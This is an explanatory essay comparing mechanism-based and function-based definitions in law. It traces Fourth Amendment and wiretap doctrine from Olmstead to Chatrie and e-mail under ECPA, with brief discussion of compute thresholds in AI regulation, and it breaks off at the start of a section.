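# Mechanism-based and function-based definitions in surveillance law and AI regulation

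## Two ways for a law to define a technology

Drafters of a law about a technology can define what it covers in two basic ways. A mechanism-based definition identifies a thing by its technical means, such as its parts, its medium of transmission or how it was made. A function-based definition identifies a thing by what it does, can do or brings about, whatever the technical means. American legislatures have used both kinds for decades in laws on wiretapping and recording, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union now use both in rules on computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI). The choice affects how long a law remains suitable as devices change, how easily people can design around it, and how confidently they can tell beforehand whether it applies to them.

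### One rule written two ways

Suppose a legislature that wants to stop eavesdropping is considering two drafts. A mechanism-based draft forbids "tapping a telephone wire", and a function-based draft forbids "secretly overhearing a private conversation". As long as eavesdroppers mostly tap telephone lines, the two drafts cover much the same people. If eavesdroppers switch to tools that don't tap a wire, only the function-based draft still covers them.

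A radio bug is a small microphone and transmitter that someone hides in a room. It picks up everything said there, including one end of any telephone call. The ban on secret overhearing applies to the bug, but the ban on wiretapping does not, because the bug touches no wire.

E-mail is a harder case. Suppose a woman writes in confidence to a friend, who forwards the message to a colleague. Nobody has tapped a telephone wire, so the first draft again does not apply. It is unclear whether the second does, because the colleague reads rather than hears, and one message may not be a conversation. If a judge interprets the words broadly enough to cover the colleague, gossip becomes a crime. But if the judge keeps to their ordinary meaning, the law does not cover a stranger who has set up the woman's account to send him a copy of everything she writes.

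An AI note-taker is a program that joins a video call, transcribes it and sends a summary to the person who added it. Here too there is no wire to tap, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has overheard the call. Software does the transcribing, and the company that runs it may store the transcript without any employee reading it. It is also unclear whether the note-taker is secret if its name appears in a list of participants that nobody looked at.

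The wiretapping draft clearly covers none of the three cases. The overhearing draft clearly covers the bug, but its application to the other two is arguable. The trade-off is roughly between certainty and coverage. Someone about to clip onto a telephone line can tell that the first draft applies to them, while someone about to start an AI note-taker can't be sure whether the second does. The first draft can also cover the wrong people, such as a repair technician who taps a telephone wire by clipping on a test handset to find a fault.

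Most statutes fall between these two. Law professor Paul Ohm describes a spectrum from "tech-specific" laws, which correspond to mechanism-based definitions, to "tech-neutral" laws, which correspond to function-based ones, in "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws", an article in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). One subsection of the federal Wiretap Act, the 1968 statute that forbids intercepting other people's communications, contains exceptions from all along the spectrum. It has a function-based exception for electronic communications that are "readily accessible to the general public" and a mechanism-based one for certain radio transmissions on the bands set aside for amateur and citizens band radio. An exception for tracing a transmission that causes harmful interference falls in between.

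A definition's wording can also mislead readers about whether it is based on mechanism or function. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, defines a computer with a list of technical kinds (electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical) and then adds "or other high speed data processing device". Ohm reads the list as covering everything, and a federal appeals court read it the same way in 2005, when it counted mobile phones, iPods and the wireless base station in a coffee shop as computers.

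The compute thresholds in some AI laws can mislead in the opposite direction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies, such as the 10^26 operations in recent American laws. It depends on what went into making the model, although it looks neutral because it mentions no type of chip or training method. Two models with the same training compute may differ a good deal in what they can do, which is what concerns a legislator worried about a model that helps someone build a weapon. A compute threshold therefore belongs near the mechanism end, alongside the telephone wire.

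### Proxies, drift and avoidance

The wire and the operation count are both proxies, measurable features that a rule uses because they tend to accompany what the rule is really about. Kenneth Wainstein, a senior Justice Department official, used the word this way in 2007, when he told a Senate committee that Congress had written the foreign intelligence surveillance law around how messages travelled as a proxy for the targets it had in mind.

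A proxy is under-inclusive when it misses cases that the rule's purpose covers, and over-inclusive when it catches cases that the purpose does not. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates both with a standard lawyers' example, a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule is over-inclusive if it excludes a "bubble car" that makes no noise, gives off no fumes and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. It is under-inclusive if it does not cover a "hover car" that flies noisily over the park without entering it. She adds that fit can only be judged against a particular goal. The park rule may serve several goals, such as reducing noise, keeping the air clean and helping the rule-maker win re-election, and a change that improves its fit with one may worsen its fit with another.

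Lawmakers often knowingly accept rules that don't fit their goals exactly. In a park, they could enact the goal itself by forbidding "noise that disturbs other visitors", but then every visitor and warden would have to judge what disturbs whom. Technological change causes problems because it upsets the balance between accuracy and clarity that drafters chose for the machines of their own day.

Drift occurs when technological change makes a definition fit its purpose less well, without anyone trying to escape the rule. Bennett Moses gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying. Its drafters had digital tapes in mind. Copying then moved to the Internet, where the Act did little for copyright owners, though the Internet's inventors were not trying to escape it. Avoidance occurs when someone deliberately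 designs a product or activity to fall outside a definition. Her example is a tax lawyer who finds a loophole and rearranges a client's affairs to use it.

Drift and avoidance call for different repairs. A legislature that rewrites a definition around the new technology after drift can expect it to work for some years, but after avoidance, people will look for gaps in the new definition as carefully as they did in the old one. Drift can leave a law too broad or too narrow, whereas people who practise avoidance nearly always want to fall outside the law. The two can be hard to tell apart. A company that switches to a cheaper technique may find that the new one also falls outside the law, and only its internal plans would show which reason came first.

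Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain why legislators use compute and model size as proxies when regulating AI. A system built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants, has a purpose that a rule can address. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, write children's stories and suggest computer code, and these uses have little in common besides the model's technical make-up. Compute is easy to define and measure, but Wang and Barocas argue that such features are often poor proxies for the many harms that different uses could cause. They recommend that regulators focus on uses and impacts and use technical proxies sparingly. Their objection is strongest against a law that tries to deal with every harm at once. A law concerned with a few extreme abilities only needs compute to track those abilities, and whether it does is an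 empirical question.

### The argument over technology neutrality

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should treat technologies alike if they do the same thing. It is the usual reason for preferring function-based definitions, and many lawmakers accept it almost without question. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that its supporters use the phrase in several different senses, and asked whether neutrality achieves what legislators want from it. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, separate three meanings: that a standard should describe the required result and leave the means open, that the same principles should apply whatever the technology, or that regulators should refrain from steering a market towards a technology they favour.

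Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats technology neutrality as a matter of degree. Legislation on information and communication technology should be abstract enough to last but specific enough to give people legal certainty. The right balance depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the text leaves for interpretation. He suggests ways to combine durability with certainty, including legislating at more than one level and mixing abstract and concrete rules that are evaluated periodically. For instance, a statute might forbid secret overhearing while a regulation under it lists the devices currently covered.

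Ohm is the most direct critic of the principle, at least for surveillance. He first reconstructs the case for it, which he says rests on three premises.

One premise of technological neutrality is that if two technologies have the same effect, it seems arbitrary for one to be legal and the other not. Ohm accepts this, but points out that someone has to show that the technologies are alike. His example is the dispute over whether border officers may search laptops as freely as they search luggage. Civil liberties groups argued that a laptop holds so much of a person's life that it is more like a home than a notepad. Nathan Sales, a law professor and former Justice Department official, argued that technological neutrality requires the same rule for laptops as for paper. Ohm thinks the whole question is which comparison is better, and that adding a "principle" of neutrality counts the same consideration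 twice. European telecoms law supports his point. As Maxwell and Bourreau describe it, regulators there apply the same competition test to every kind of network, and the test often leads to heavier duties on fixed lines than on mobile ones.

Supporters of function-based definitions also assume that technology changes faster than legislatures can act, so a law tied to one machine soon becomes outdated. Ohm responds that function-based wording avoids missing things by covering too much. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telecommunications carriers to build networks that the police can tap. Congress held its hearings almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but it applied the law to "telecommunications carriers" generally. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the law to broadband Internet providers and some Internet telephone services,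 over the protests of libraries and universities, and an appeals court upheld the extension. The general wording allowed the law to cover newer technology, but Congress had barely discussed whether it should.

Bennett Moses doubts that neutral wording can do what this premise requires. Her example is a hypothetical rule that all cars must have ABS, an anti-lock braking system. Regulators could make the rule fairer by requiring cars to stop within a given distance on a wet road, whatever brakes they use. But that would disadvantage a future car with poor brakes and a radar that detects hazards early. Regulators could instead require that a car not collide harmfully with an obstacle that comes into view at a given distance, but that rule would not address vehicles that fly. Each rewrite covers more machines but gives their manufacturers less guidance. The only wording that would suit every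 future invention is something like a duty to preserve human life, which would not help a car manufacturer decide what to build.

Function words have another weakness, as the AI note-taker has already shown. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that a law may name no technology and still assume one. "Overhearing", for example, suggests a person listening at a door. Bennett Moses gives the similar example of "mother", which was clear until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth. Drafters can reduce ordinary vagueness by adding definitions, but they cannot define a distinction that nobody has yet had reason to draw.

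The remaining premise is that legislators understand technology poorly, so they should write in general terms and leave the details to others. Ohm replies that in surveillance those others are usually the agencies that do the surveillance, which he thinks are no better than Congress at grasping complex technology and have a record of widening their own powers. He argues for mechanism-based surveillance laws because they work as what he calls technology sunsets. Such a law lapses when people move to a new technology, and the government then has to come back to Congress and justify the powers it wants. An ordinary sunset clause, which ends a law after a fixed number of years, forces a debate on an arbitrary date, perhaps long before anything has changed or long after.

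His chief example is the federal statute on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. Its older wording, which referred to "numbers dialed", applied easily to both landlines and mobile phones but did not fit the Internet, so Congress had to reconsider it. He calls the timing near-optimal, which seems generous because the Justice Department had been asking for the change for several years and Congress made it only in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

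Ohm recommends that Congress use terms one or two steps more general than the name of a particular device, such as "packet-capture device", but much narrower than "software". He thinks Congress made a mistake in 2002 when, after a public outcry over Carnivore, an FBI device for filtering Internet traffic, it passed a reporting law that referred to the device by its new name, DCS-1000. He also concedes that his scheme needs a function-based rule to cover the interval between a law's lapse and its replacement. In surveillance the Constitution supplies one, because since *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court has generally judged searches by whether they invade a reasonable expectation of privacy.

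Both conditions are harder to meet outside surveillance. An agency that wants a new power has a strong reason to ask Congress for it, but a company that a narrow duty no longer covers has a strong incentive to keep quiet, and the people the duty protected may not know that it has lapsed. Ohm's argument therefore applies only partly to AI laws, because developers will not ask the legislature to replace an outdated compute threshold with a better one.

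Two more recent proposals are for judges rather than drafters. Finnegan (2024), in *The Technology Canon*, a student note in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, proposes a rule for interpreting old statutes. The rule applies when a new technology fairly falls within the statute's words but differs materially from what existed when the legislature passed the law. A judge should then read the statute in light of the "mischief" behind it, meaning the problem that prompted it. Finnegan prefers mischief to legislative intent because nobody can say what lawmakers would have thought of something they could not imagine, whereas the problem they were reacting to left evidence outside the legislature. In 1986, for example, a man who called himself Captain Midnight overrode the satellite signal of the television channel HBO, and prosecutors could charge him only with a misdemeanour. Congress made such interference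 a felony that same year.

In the two invented drafts, the canon would help with the AI note-taker. If a judge accepts that a machine can "overhear", the mischief of strangers learning what people said in confidence suggests which note-takers should count. The canon would not help with the radio bug, because no fair reading of "tapping a telephone wire" includes a device with no wire. It helps when a law's words are doubtful, but mechanism-based definitions more often fail when their words are clear.

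In *Law Proofing the Future*, a January 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, Dickinson argues that legislatures should rarely write technology laws. The article traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press through comic books and video games to generative AI. Dickinson thinks lawmakers cannot gather enough knowledge to predict a technology's course, the largest companies will shape the rules, and agencies burdened with procedure will be slow to correct them. He points to a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages, after which the small platform Bluesky left the state. Long-standing general law on fraud, injury, contract and crime is already function-based, he says, and courts can extend it case by case.

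Ohm partly agrees about courts. A judge's mistake about a technology binds few people at first, and later cases can expose it, while a legislature's mistake applies to everyone at once and is hard to reverse. But courts wait for someone to sue. A person whose conversation a hidden device has recorded may never find out, and damages are a poor remedy for harm on the scale of a weapon attack. Dickinson's case is most persuasive where injuries are visible and a court can put a price on them, and the injuries of most concern in surveillance and AI law often meet neither condition.

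These writers disagree partly about values, but also about how soon definitions usually fail, who exploits the failure, and whether legislatures return to revise them. Asking five questions about each law helps settle these factual disagreements.

1. What does the definition name? It may be a wire, a device, a number of operations, an effect on other people, or a mixture.
2. Can a person tell in advance whether the law covers them? This is the certainty that Koops weighs against durability. It matters most in criminal law, where a wrong guess can mean prison.
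3. What was the first misfit? It may be something the definition missed or something it wrongly caught.
4. Was there avoidance? The escape of a new technology is not enough to show it. There has to be some sign that people chose a design because of the definition.
5. Who repaired the definition, how, and after how long? A court may have stretched the words, an agency may have issued a new rule, or the legislature may have started again. In some cases nobody has repaired it yet.

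## Telephone tapping and the Fourth Amendment, from Olmstead to Katz and after

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures", but does not define a search. If what the police do counts as a search, they generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If it doesn't count, the amendment lets them do it to anyone without a reason. The Supreme Court used a mechanism-based definition of a search from 1928 until 1967 and has mainly used a function-based one since, although the amendment's text has not changed.

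### Trespass as the test of a search

The mechanism-based definition comes from the Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Roy Olmstead ran a liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition, with sales of more than two million dollars a year. Customers ordered by telephone. Four federal officers listened in for months by joining small wires to the telephone lines in the basement of the large building that housed the main office and in the streets near the smugglers' homes. They never entered the smugglers' property.

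Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for five of the nine Justices, held in Olmstead that the wiretapping was neither a search nor a seizure. He read the Fourth Amendment as covering only material things, so a search or seizure required officers to enter a private place or take something tangible. These officers had only listened. The wires beyond Olmstead's walls, Taft wrote, were no more part of his house than the highways along which they ran. Taft distinguished an older decision protecting sealed letters in the post on the grounds that a letter is a paper and that the government carries it under a legal monopoly, but had taken no such care of telephone calls.

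This definition was very clear for the police, since an officer who stayed off the suspect's property and took nothing away did not violate the Amendment. But it had little to do with what telephone users would mind. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that a private call is essentially the same as a sealed letter, and that tapping a line intrudes further than opening a letter because the listener also hears everyone who calls. He predicted that the government would one day reproduce papers in court without removing them from the drawer. In the National Constitution Center's summary, he held that judges had to protect at least as much privacy as people had enjoyed at the founding. He would therefore have applied the Amendment to every unjustifiable intrusion on privacy, "whatever the means employed". His definition is function-based and has the usual drawback that a police officer cannot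 look up which intrusions are unjustifiable.

*Goldman v. United States* (1942) shows how arbitrary the trespass line became. Federal agents entered a suspect's office at night and hid a listening device, which failed the next day. They then went into the room next door and held a detectaphone, a sensitive microphone with an amplifier, against the shared wall. The Court found no search, because the earlier trespass had not helped the agents hear anything and the detectaphone had stayed on their side of the wall.

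In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), police in Washington, D.C., suspected that a row house was a gambling den. From the empty house next door, they pushed a foot-long spike with a microphone attached into the shared wall until it touched a heating duct, which carried sound from all over the house to their earphones. The Court held unanimously that this was a search because the spike had entered the premises. It left *Goldman* standing but declined to go beyond it "by even a fraction of an inch". The suspects in both cases had lost the privacy of what they said indoors. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the result in *Silverman*, complained that the Court was drawing distinctions between kinds of electronic equipment when it should have asked only whether the police had invaded the privacy of the home.

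### Section 605 and the words "intercept and divulge"

Taft had suggested in *Olmstead* that Congress could protect telephone messages by barring intercepted ones from evidence in federal criminal trials. Six years later Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, mainly a law for regulating telephone, telegraph and radio companies. Under Section 605, "no person" could, without the sender's authorization, "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937) the Court held that "no person" included federal agents, and that testifying in court about a tapped call divulged its contents. Two years later it also excluded evidence that agents had found by following up on tapped calls.

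On paper this reversed the practical result of *Olmstead*, but the tapping continued because the Justice Department relied on the word "and". In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson told Congress that the offence consisted of intercepting and divulging together, so anyone could tap a telephone and act on what he heard as long as he did not divulge or publish it. The department also held that a government official did not divulge a message by passing it to another official. Agents could therefore tap for intelligence, or for leads they hoped to hide from the defence, and risk only losing a prosecution. State courts could still admit the evidence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Schwartz v. Texas* (1952).

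The word "intercept" in section 605 also caused trouble. The lawyers in *Goldman* argued that the agents had violated the section when their detectaphone picked up a suspect speaking into his office telephone. The Court replied that the agents had overheard a man talking in a room, and that the statute covered only a message on its way through the telephone system. The eavesdropping thus fell outside the constitutional definition because the agents stayed behind a wall, and outside the statutory definition because they did not touch a line. Section 605 also shows the problem with requiring two acts, interception and disclosure, when the first causes the harm. In 1968, Congress replaced it for telephone conversations with the Wiretap Act, which also covered face-to-face conversations.

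### The telephone booth

By then the Court had changed its own definition in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Charles Katz telephoned betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston, using a public telephone booth at about the same time each morning. FBI agents attached a listening and recording device to the outside of the booth and recorded his end of six conversations, which averaged about three minutes each. An appeals court upheld his conviction because there had been "no physical entrance" into the booth.

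The lawyers in *Katz* argued about whether a telephone booth was a "constitutionally protected area". Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the majority, rejected that question because the Amendment "protects people, not places". What a person knowingly exposes to the public gets no protection even at home, while what he tries to keep private may get it even in a public place. When the government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, Stewart answered that Katz had gone in to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye. A person who shuts the door and pays for the call is entitled to assume that his words will not be broadcast to the world. It made no difference that the device had not pierced the wall. Stewart concluded that decisions since *Olmstead* and *Goldman* had undermined both cases, and the Court abandoned their trespass doctrine.

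The government then asked the Court to excuse the agents because they had relied on *Olmstead* and *Goldman*. Their reliance is a sign of avoidance, since attaching the device to the outside of the booth kept them within the old trespass rule. Stewart accepted that the agents had acted with restraint and that a judge could have authorised exactly what they did. But they had set the limits themselves, without a judge, so the evidence could not be used.

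Stewart did not say how to tell what a person may keep private. Justice John Marshall Harlan offered a test in a separate opinion that no other Justice joined. The person must have shown an actual, subjective expectation of privacy, and the expectation must be one that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable. The Court later adopted this test. It names no device, medium or place, which makes it about as function-based as a definition can be. The Court itself had corrected Olmstead in Katz, thirty-nine years after deciding it. Justice Hugo Black, the only dissenter in Katz, objected that eavesdropping at windows was an old practice, that the drafters of the Amendment could have forbidden it in plain words, and that it was not the role of judges to update the text.

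### Bank records, dialled numbers and the third-party doctrine

The *Katz* test is so open that its scope depends on how judges apply it, and within twelve years the Court had applied it in a way that left a great deal unprotected. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still used subpoenas to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that there had been no search, because he had given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on.

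*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to telephones. After a robbery in Baltimore, the victim got threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. At the request of the police, who had no warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register at its own offices to record the numbers that Michael Smith dialled from home, and it recorded a call to the victim. The Court held that Smith could not reasonably expect privacy in numbers that he had "voluntarily conveyed" to the company. Under the resulting rule, known as the third-party doctrine, information that a person gives to someone else loses its Fourth Amendment protection.

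Two dissents in *Smith* anticipated most of the later criticism. Justice Stewart pointed out that the telephone company's equipment carries a caller's words as well as the numbers, so a rule that denied protection to whatever a caller hands to the company would leave Katz himself unprotected. He also wrote that a list of the numbers a person calls can reveal intimate details of a life. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that it was idle to speak of assuming a risk when people have no realistic alternative to using a telephone. Stewart had written the *Katz* opinion, so his dissent is good evidence that the *Katz* test settles little. Congress later passed a statute on pen registers, as it had on bank records after *Miller*, so legislation protected people whom the function-based definition had not.

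The best-known defence of the doctrine is *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009) by Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime. He argues, among other things, that the doctrine keeps the Fourth Amendment neutral as technology changes. A man who once had to walk to a bookmaker's shop, where an officer could watch him, can now place the bet by telephone from home. If the Amendment protected everything he did through an intermediary, he could hide the part of the crime that used to be visible. The doctrine keeps the old balance by treating the record of the call like the walk to the shop.

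Kerr also argues that the third-party doctrine gives police certainty. An officer who finds information held by a company cannot know its history, such as whether the customer expected secrecy when handing it over. Under the doctrine, the officer needs to know only where the information is now. Justice Neil Gorsuch later replied that "the king always wins" is also a clear rule. Kerr's neutrality argument is persuasive for records that replace something the police could have seen, such as a trip to a shop. But people now read, search for medical advice and write to friends through companies that keep records, and an officer on the pavement in 1970 could not have observed most of that.

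Kerr later argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that courts do, and should, tighten the rules when a new tool makes the police much stronger and loosen them when it helps criminals hide. On this view, the third-party doctrine is one such adjustment, and courts could change it if records held by third parties became a new source of police power.

### Heat, car trackers and cell towers

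In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the function-based test worked as its supporters had hoped. Federal agents parked across the street from Danny Kyllo's house and scanned it with a thermal imager, a camera that registers heat. Part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. Under *Olmstead* this could not have been a search. The dissenting Justices wanted a similar distinction, between devices that see through a wall and those that only pick up heat coming off it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, rejected this as a "mechanical interpretation" of the Amendment, because a microphone outside a house also picks up only sound coming from it.

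Scalia nevertheless added a condition about the device, that the ruling applies at least where the technology is "not in general public use". In 2001 few people owned a thermal imager, but today consumers can buy one that plugs into a phone. If judges apply this condition, the protection shrinks as the equipment gets cheaper, even if no one decides to shrink it. A test based on what people reasonably expect has the same weakness, because people expect less privacy as surveillance spreads.

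The trespass test also returned. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Five Justices held that this was a search because the officers had physically intruded on his property to get information. They said *Katz* had added to the old test without replacing it. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected that the majority had given great weight to the trivial act of attaching a small device and little to the long tracking that followed. If the police had used a tracker that came with the car, there would have been no trespass. He and four other Justices, in two separate opinions, would have found that long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Having both tests helps a suspect because the trespass test provides a clear minimum and the expectation test can reach beyond it.

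*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) involved no physical trespass. Investigators of a string of shop robberies ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. About a hundred times a day, the records placed him within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Five Justices held that obtaining them was a search. They refused to apply the third-party doctrine because the records were far more revealing than dialled numbers or cheques, and because nobody really chooses to share them, since a phone produces them just by being on. They limited the ruling to seven days or more and left shorter periods open. In *Implementing Carpenter*, Kerr, who had filed a brief on the government's side, described the decision as an equilibrium adjustment. He proposed limiting it to revealing records that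 exist because of digital technology and that people create without a meaningful choice.

### Two hours of location data

That left lower courts to decide how much of *Smith* and *Miller* survived, and for how long the police could track a phone without a warrant. The Supreme Court answered the second question and part of the first in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage and witnesses suggested he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police learned little else. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were inside a boundary at a given time. This one was directed at Google and covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres.

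Google had the data from Location History, an optional service that logged a user's position about every two minutes to within around twenty metres. Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users who had been in the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google provided their movements over two hours, both inside and outside the circle. The police then asked for the names of three of them, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

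Judges disagreed about whether any of this was a search. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held, over one dissent, that it was not, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court then reheard the case and, fifty-eight years after *Katz*, divided seven to seven over the same facts and the same test. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five Justices, and Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

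Kagan kept the expectation test and removed two limits on it. The government had argued that a couple of hours of location data reveal little about a person. She replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can reveal a great deal, and that the FBI's recordings in *Katz* had lasted only 18 minutes in all. She added that a grace period would raise awkward questions about when a new period begins. On the third-party doctrine, the government argued that users had chosen to turn Location History on. Kagan pointed out that Google prompted them repeatedly, often with a warning that the phone would not "work correctly" otherwise. Nearly everything people do on a phone involves opting in to something, and she held that they do not give up protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

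Alito, in dissent, described the result as a new rule that the police need a warrant for any cell-phone location information from a third party, however brief or innocuous. He meant this as a criticism, but the rule also makes the law more certain, because an officer seeking phone locations no longer has to count days or find out how a feature was switched on. The Court achieved this by attaching the function-based test to a named category of data, which moves that part of the law some way back towards mechanism. The difficult cases now concern which data fall within the category. Alito asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and whether the rule would cover location data from a service like Apple Pay. *Miller* still governs bank records, though a year of card payments may reveal as much about someone as a year of movements.

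Gorsuch thinks the test itself is at fault. He wrote that nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they should expect, and that judges are poorly placed to decide either. Kerr had found the same disorder in *Four Models of Fourth Amendment Protection* (2007), which identified four questions the Court asks when applying the test: how likely outsiders are to learn the information, how private it is, whether the police broke some other law to get it, and whether regulating the practice is good policy. He defended the disorder because he thought no single question would work for every kind of investigation. The Court's rulings also don't always match public attitudes. When Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked people in 1993 to rate the intrusiveness of fifty kinds of police investigation, respondents rated the examination of bank records as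 highly intrusive, although the Court had held that it was not a search.

Gorsuch would ask instead whether the data were Chatrie's "effects", meaning his personal property. Google's terms referred to "your information" and allowed him to edit, export and delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. Alito answered that the police had received a spreadsheet of facts about where Chatrie had been, and nobody owns the facts of his own movements. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) adds that little in existing law gives a user property in data that Google compiles and stores. Gorsuch's approach would also make a constitutional right depend partly on terms of service, which a company can rewrite.

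It is unclear how much of the third-party doctrine is left. The law professor Daniel Solove argues on the blog TeachPrivacy that the Court is shrinking the doctrine until it will rarely apply, and Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial". The majority opinion also allows a narrower reading, since its holding concerns only location records. However, its reasoning about ordinary phone use extends to almost everything on a phone.

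The uncertainty is a smaller problem for the police than for phone users. In Midlothian the police had obtained a warrant as a precaution, and an officer in doubt can usually do the same. If a court later finds the warrant defective, the good-faith exception often lets prosecutors use the evidence anyway, as the trial judge allowed here. The Justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid and returned that question to the Fourth Circuit, so Chatrie may win the argument about searches and still remain in prison. A phone user cannot ask a judge in advance whether his search history is private, and he may never learn that the police have looked at it.

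The technology had also changed before the Court ruled. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, while Chatrie's case was in progress, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it told the Justices that it could no longer answer such warrants. Alito called the procedure obsolete and the ruling pointless. A definition limited to Google's database would have been out of date when the Court announced it, but Kagan's holding covers historical phone-location records held by any company. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants.

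## E-mail and the federal Wiretap Act

In 1968, a year after *Katz*, Congress passed the Wiretap Act, which defined its central term, "intercept", as the "aural acquisition" of the contents of a wire or oral communication by means of a device. "Acquisition" is function-based, since it covers getting the contents with a clip on a telephone line, a bug in a lamp or a recorder in a briefcase. But "aural" limits the means, because the eavesdropper has to get the contents by ear.

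In 1968 the Act's definition of "wire communication" covered any communication that travelled by wire, including data on a telephone line, but the word "aural" in its definition of "intercept" excluded data, which have no words to hear. Judge Rhesa Barksdale (1994), in *Steve Jackson Games v. United States Secret Service*, cites a dictionary that defines "aural" as relating to the ear or the sense of hearing. Someone who tapped an office line in 1975 intercepted a communication if he recorded a secretary reading a letter aloud, but not if he recorded two computers exchanging the same letter.

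### What Congress changed in 1986

By the early 1980s companies were selling electronic mail. In October 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects, listed five points at which an outsider could get hold of an e-mail, from the sender's terminal to the mail company's files, and concluded that existing law offered little protection. Judge Kermit Lipez recounts the legislative history in *United States v. Councilman* (2005). Senator Patrick Leahy had just introduced a bill that would have put voice and data into a single new category, "electronic communication". The Justice Department opposed the bill. It conceded that intruding on a message in transmission was more serious than reading a stored one, but it wanted the police to need only an ordinary search warrant to seize e-mail waiting at the mail company, as they did for a letter at the post office.

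The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) kept voice and data apart. It redefined a wire communication as an "aural transfer", one that contains the human voice at some point on its way, carried at least partly by wire or cable. An oral communication is speech by someone who justifiably expects that nobody is intercepting it, which echoes *Katz*. An electronic communication is almost any other transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence". Congress also widened the definition of interception from the "aural acquisition" of contents to the "aural or other acquisition" of contents. These changes made tapping data a crime, as tapping speech had been since 1968.

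The same law created the Stored Communications Act, a separate set of rules for stored messages. The Act punishes anyone who gets into a communications provider's system without authorisation and so obtains a message in "electronic storage". Congress defined that term to cover both "any temporary, intermediate storage" incidental to a message's transmission and storage by the provider for backup.

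The rules for stored messages are weaker. To capture messages in transit, the police need a special court order, which lasts at most thirty days, is available only for certain crimes, and must direct officers to avoid capturing irrelevant communications. For stored messages they need at most an ordinary warrant. Congress also barred illegally intercepted speech from evidence but did not extend that rule to e-mail. E-mail is both transmitted and stored, so its protection depends heavily on whether someone copies it in transit or in storage.

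### One message from sender to reader

When someone sends an e-mail, their mail program passes it to a mail transfer agent, a program that formats the message and has it split into small packets. Each computer along the route stores the packets in memory, reads their destination and sends them on. At some points a computer reassembles the whole message, copies it and splits it up again for the next leg. When the packets reach the recipient's mail server, the server reassembles them, and a mail delivery agent places the message in the recipient's mailbox. The recipient's own mail program collects it later. Engineers call this method "store and forward". The trip usually takes a few seconds, and each intermediate step takes well under a second.

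| Where the message is | What happens there | How the law treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's computer | She writes it | Neither statute normally applies, though hacking law and the Fourth Amendment do |
| The cables between computers | Packets travel | In transit, under the Wiretap Act |
| Relay computers and the friend's mail server, before delivery | Machines hold the packets briefly, copy them and pass them on | In transit and in "temporary, intermediate storage" at once, so courts disagreed |
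| The mailbox, unopened | The message waits | Stored, under the Stored Communications Act |
| The mailbox, opened | The provider still has a copy | Disputed |
| The friend's computer | The friend keeps or deletes it | Neither statute normally applies |

The earliest rulings on interception involved the easier cases, in which the e-mail was already stored on a server. Courts then applied those rulings to messages still in transit.

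### Mail that had arrived

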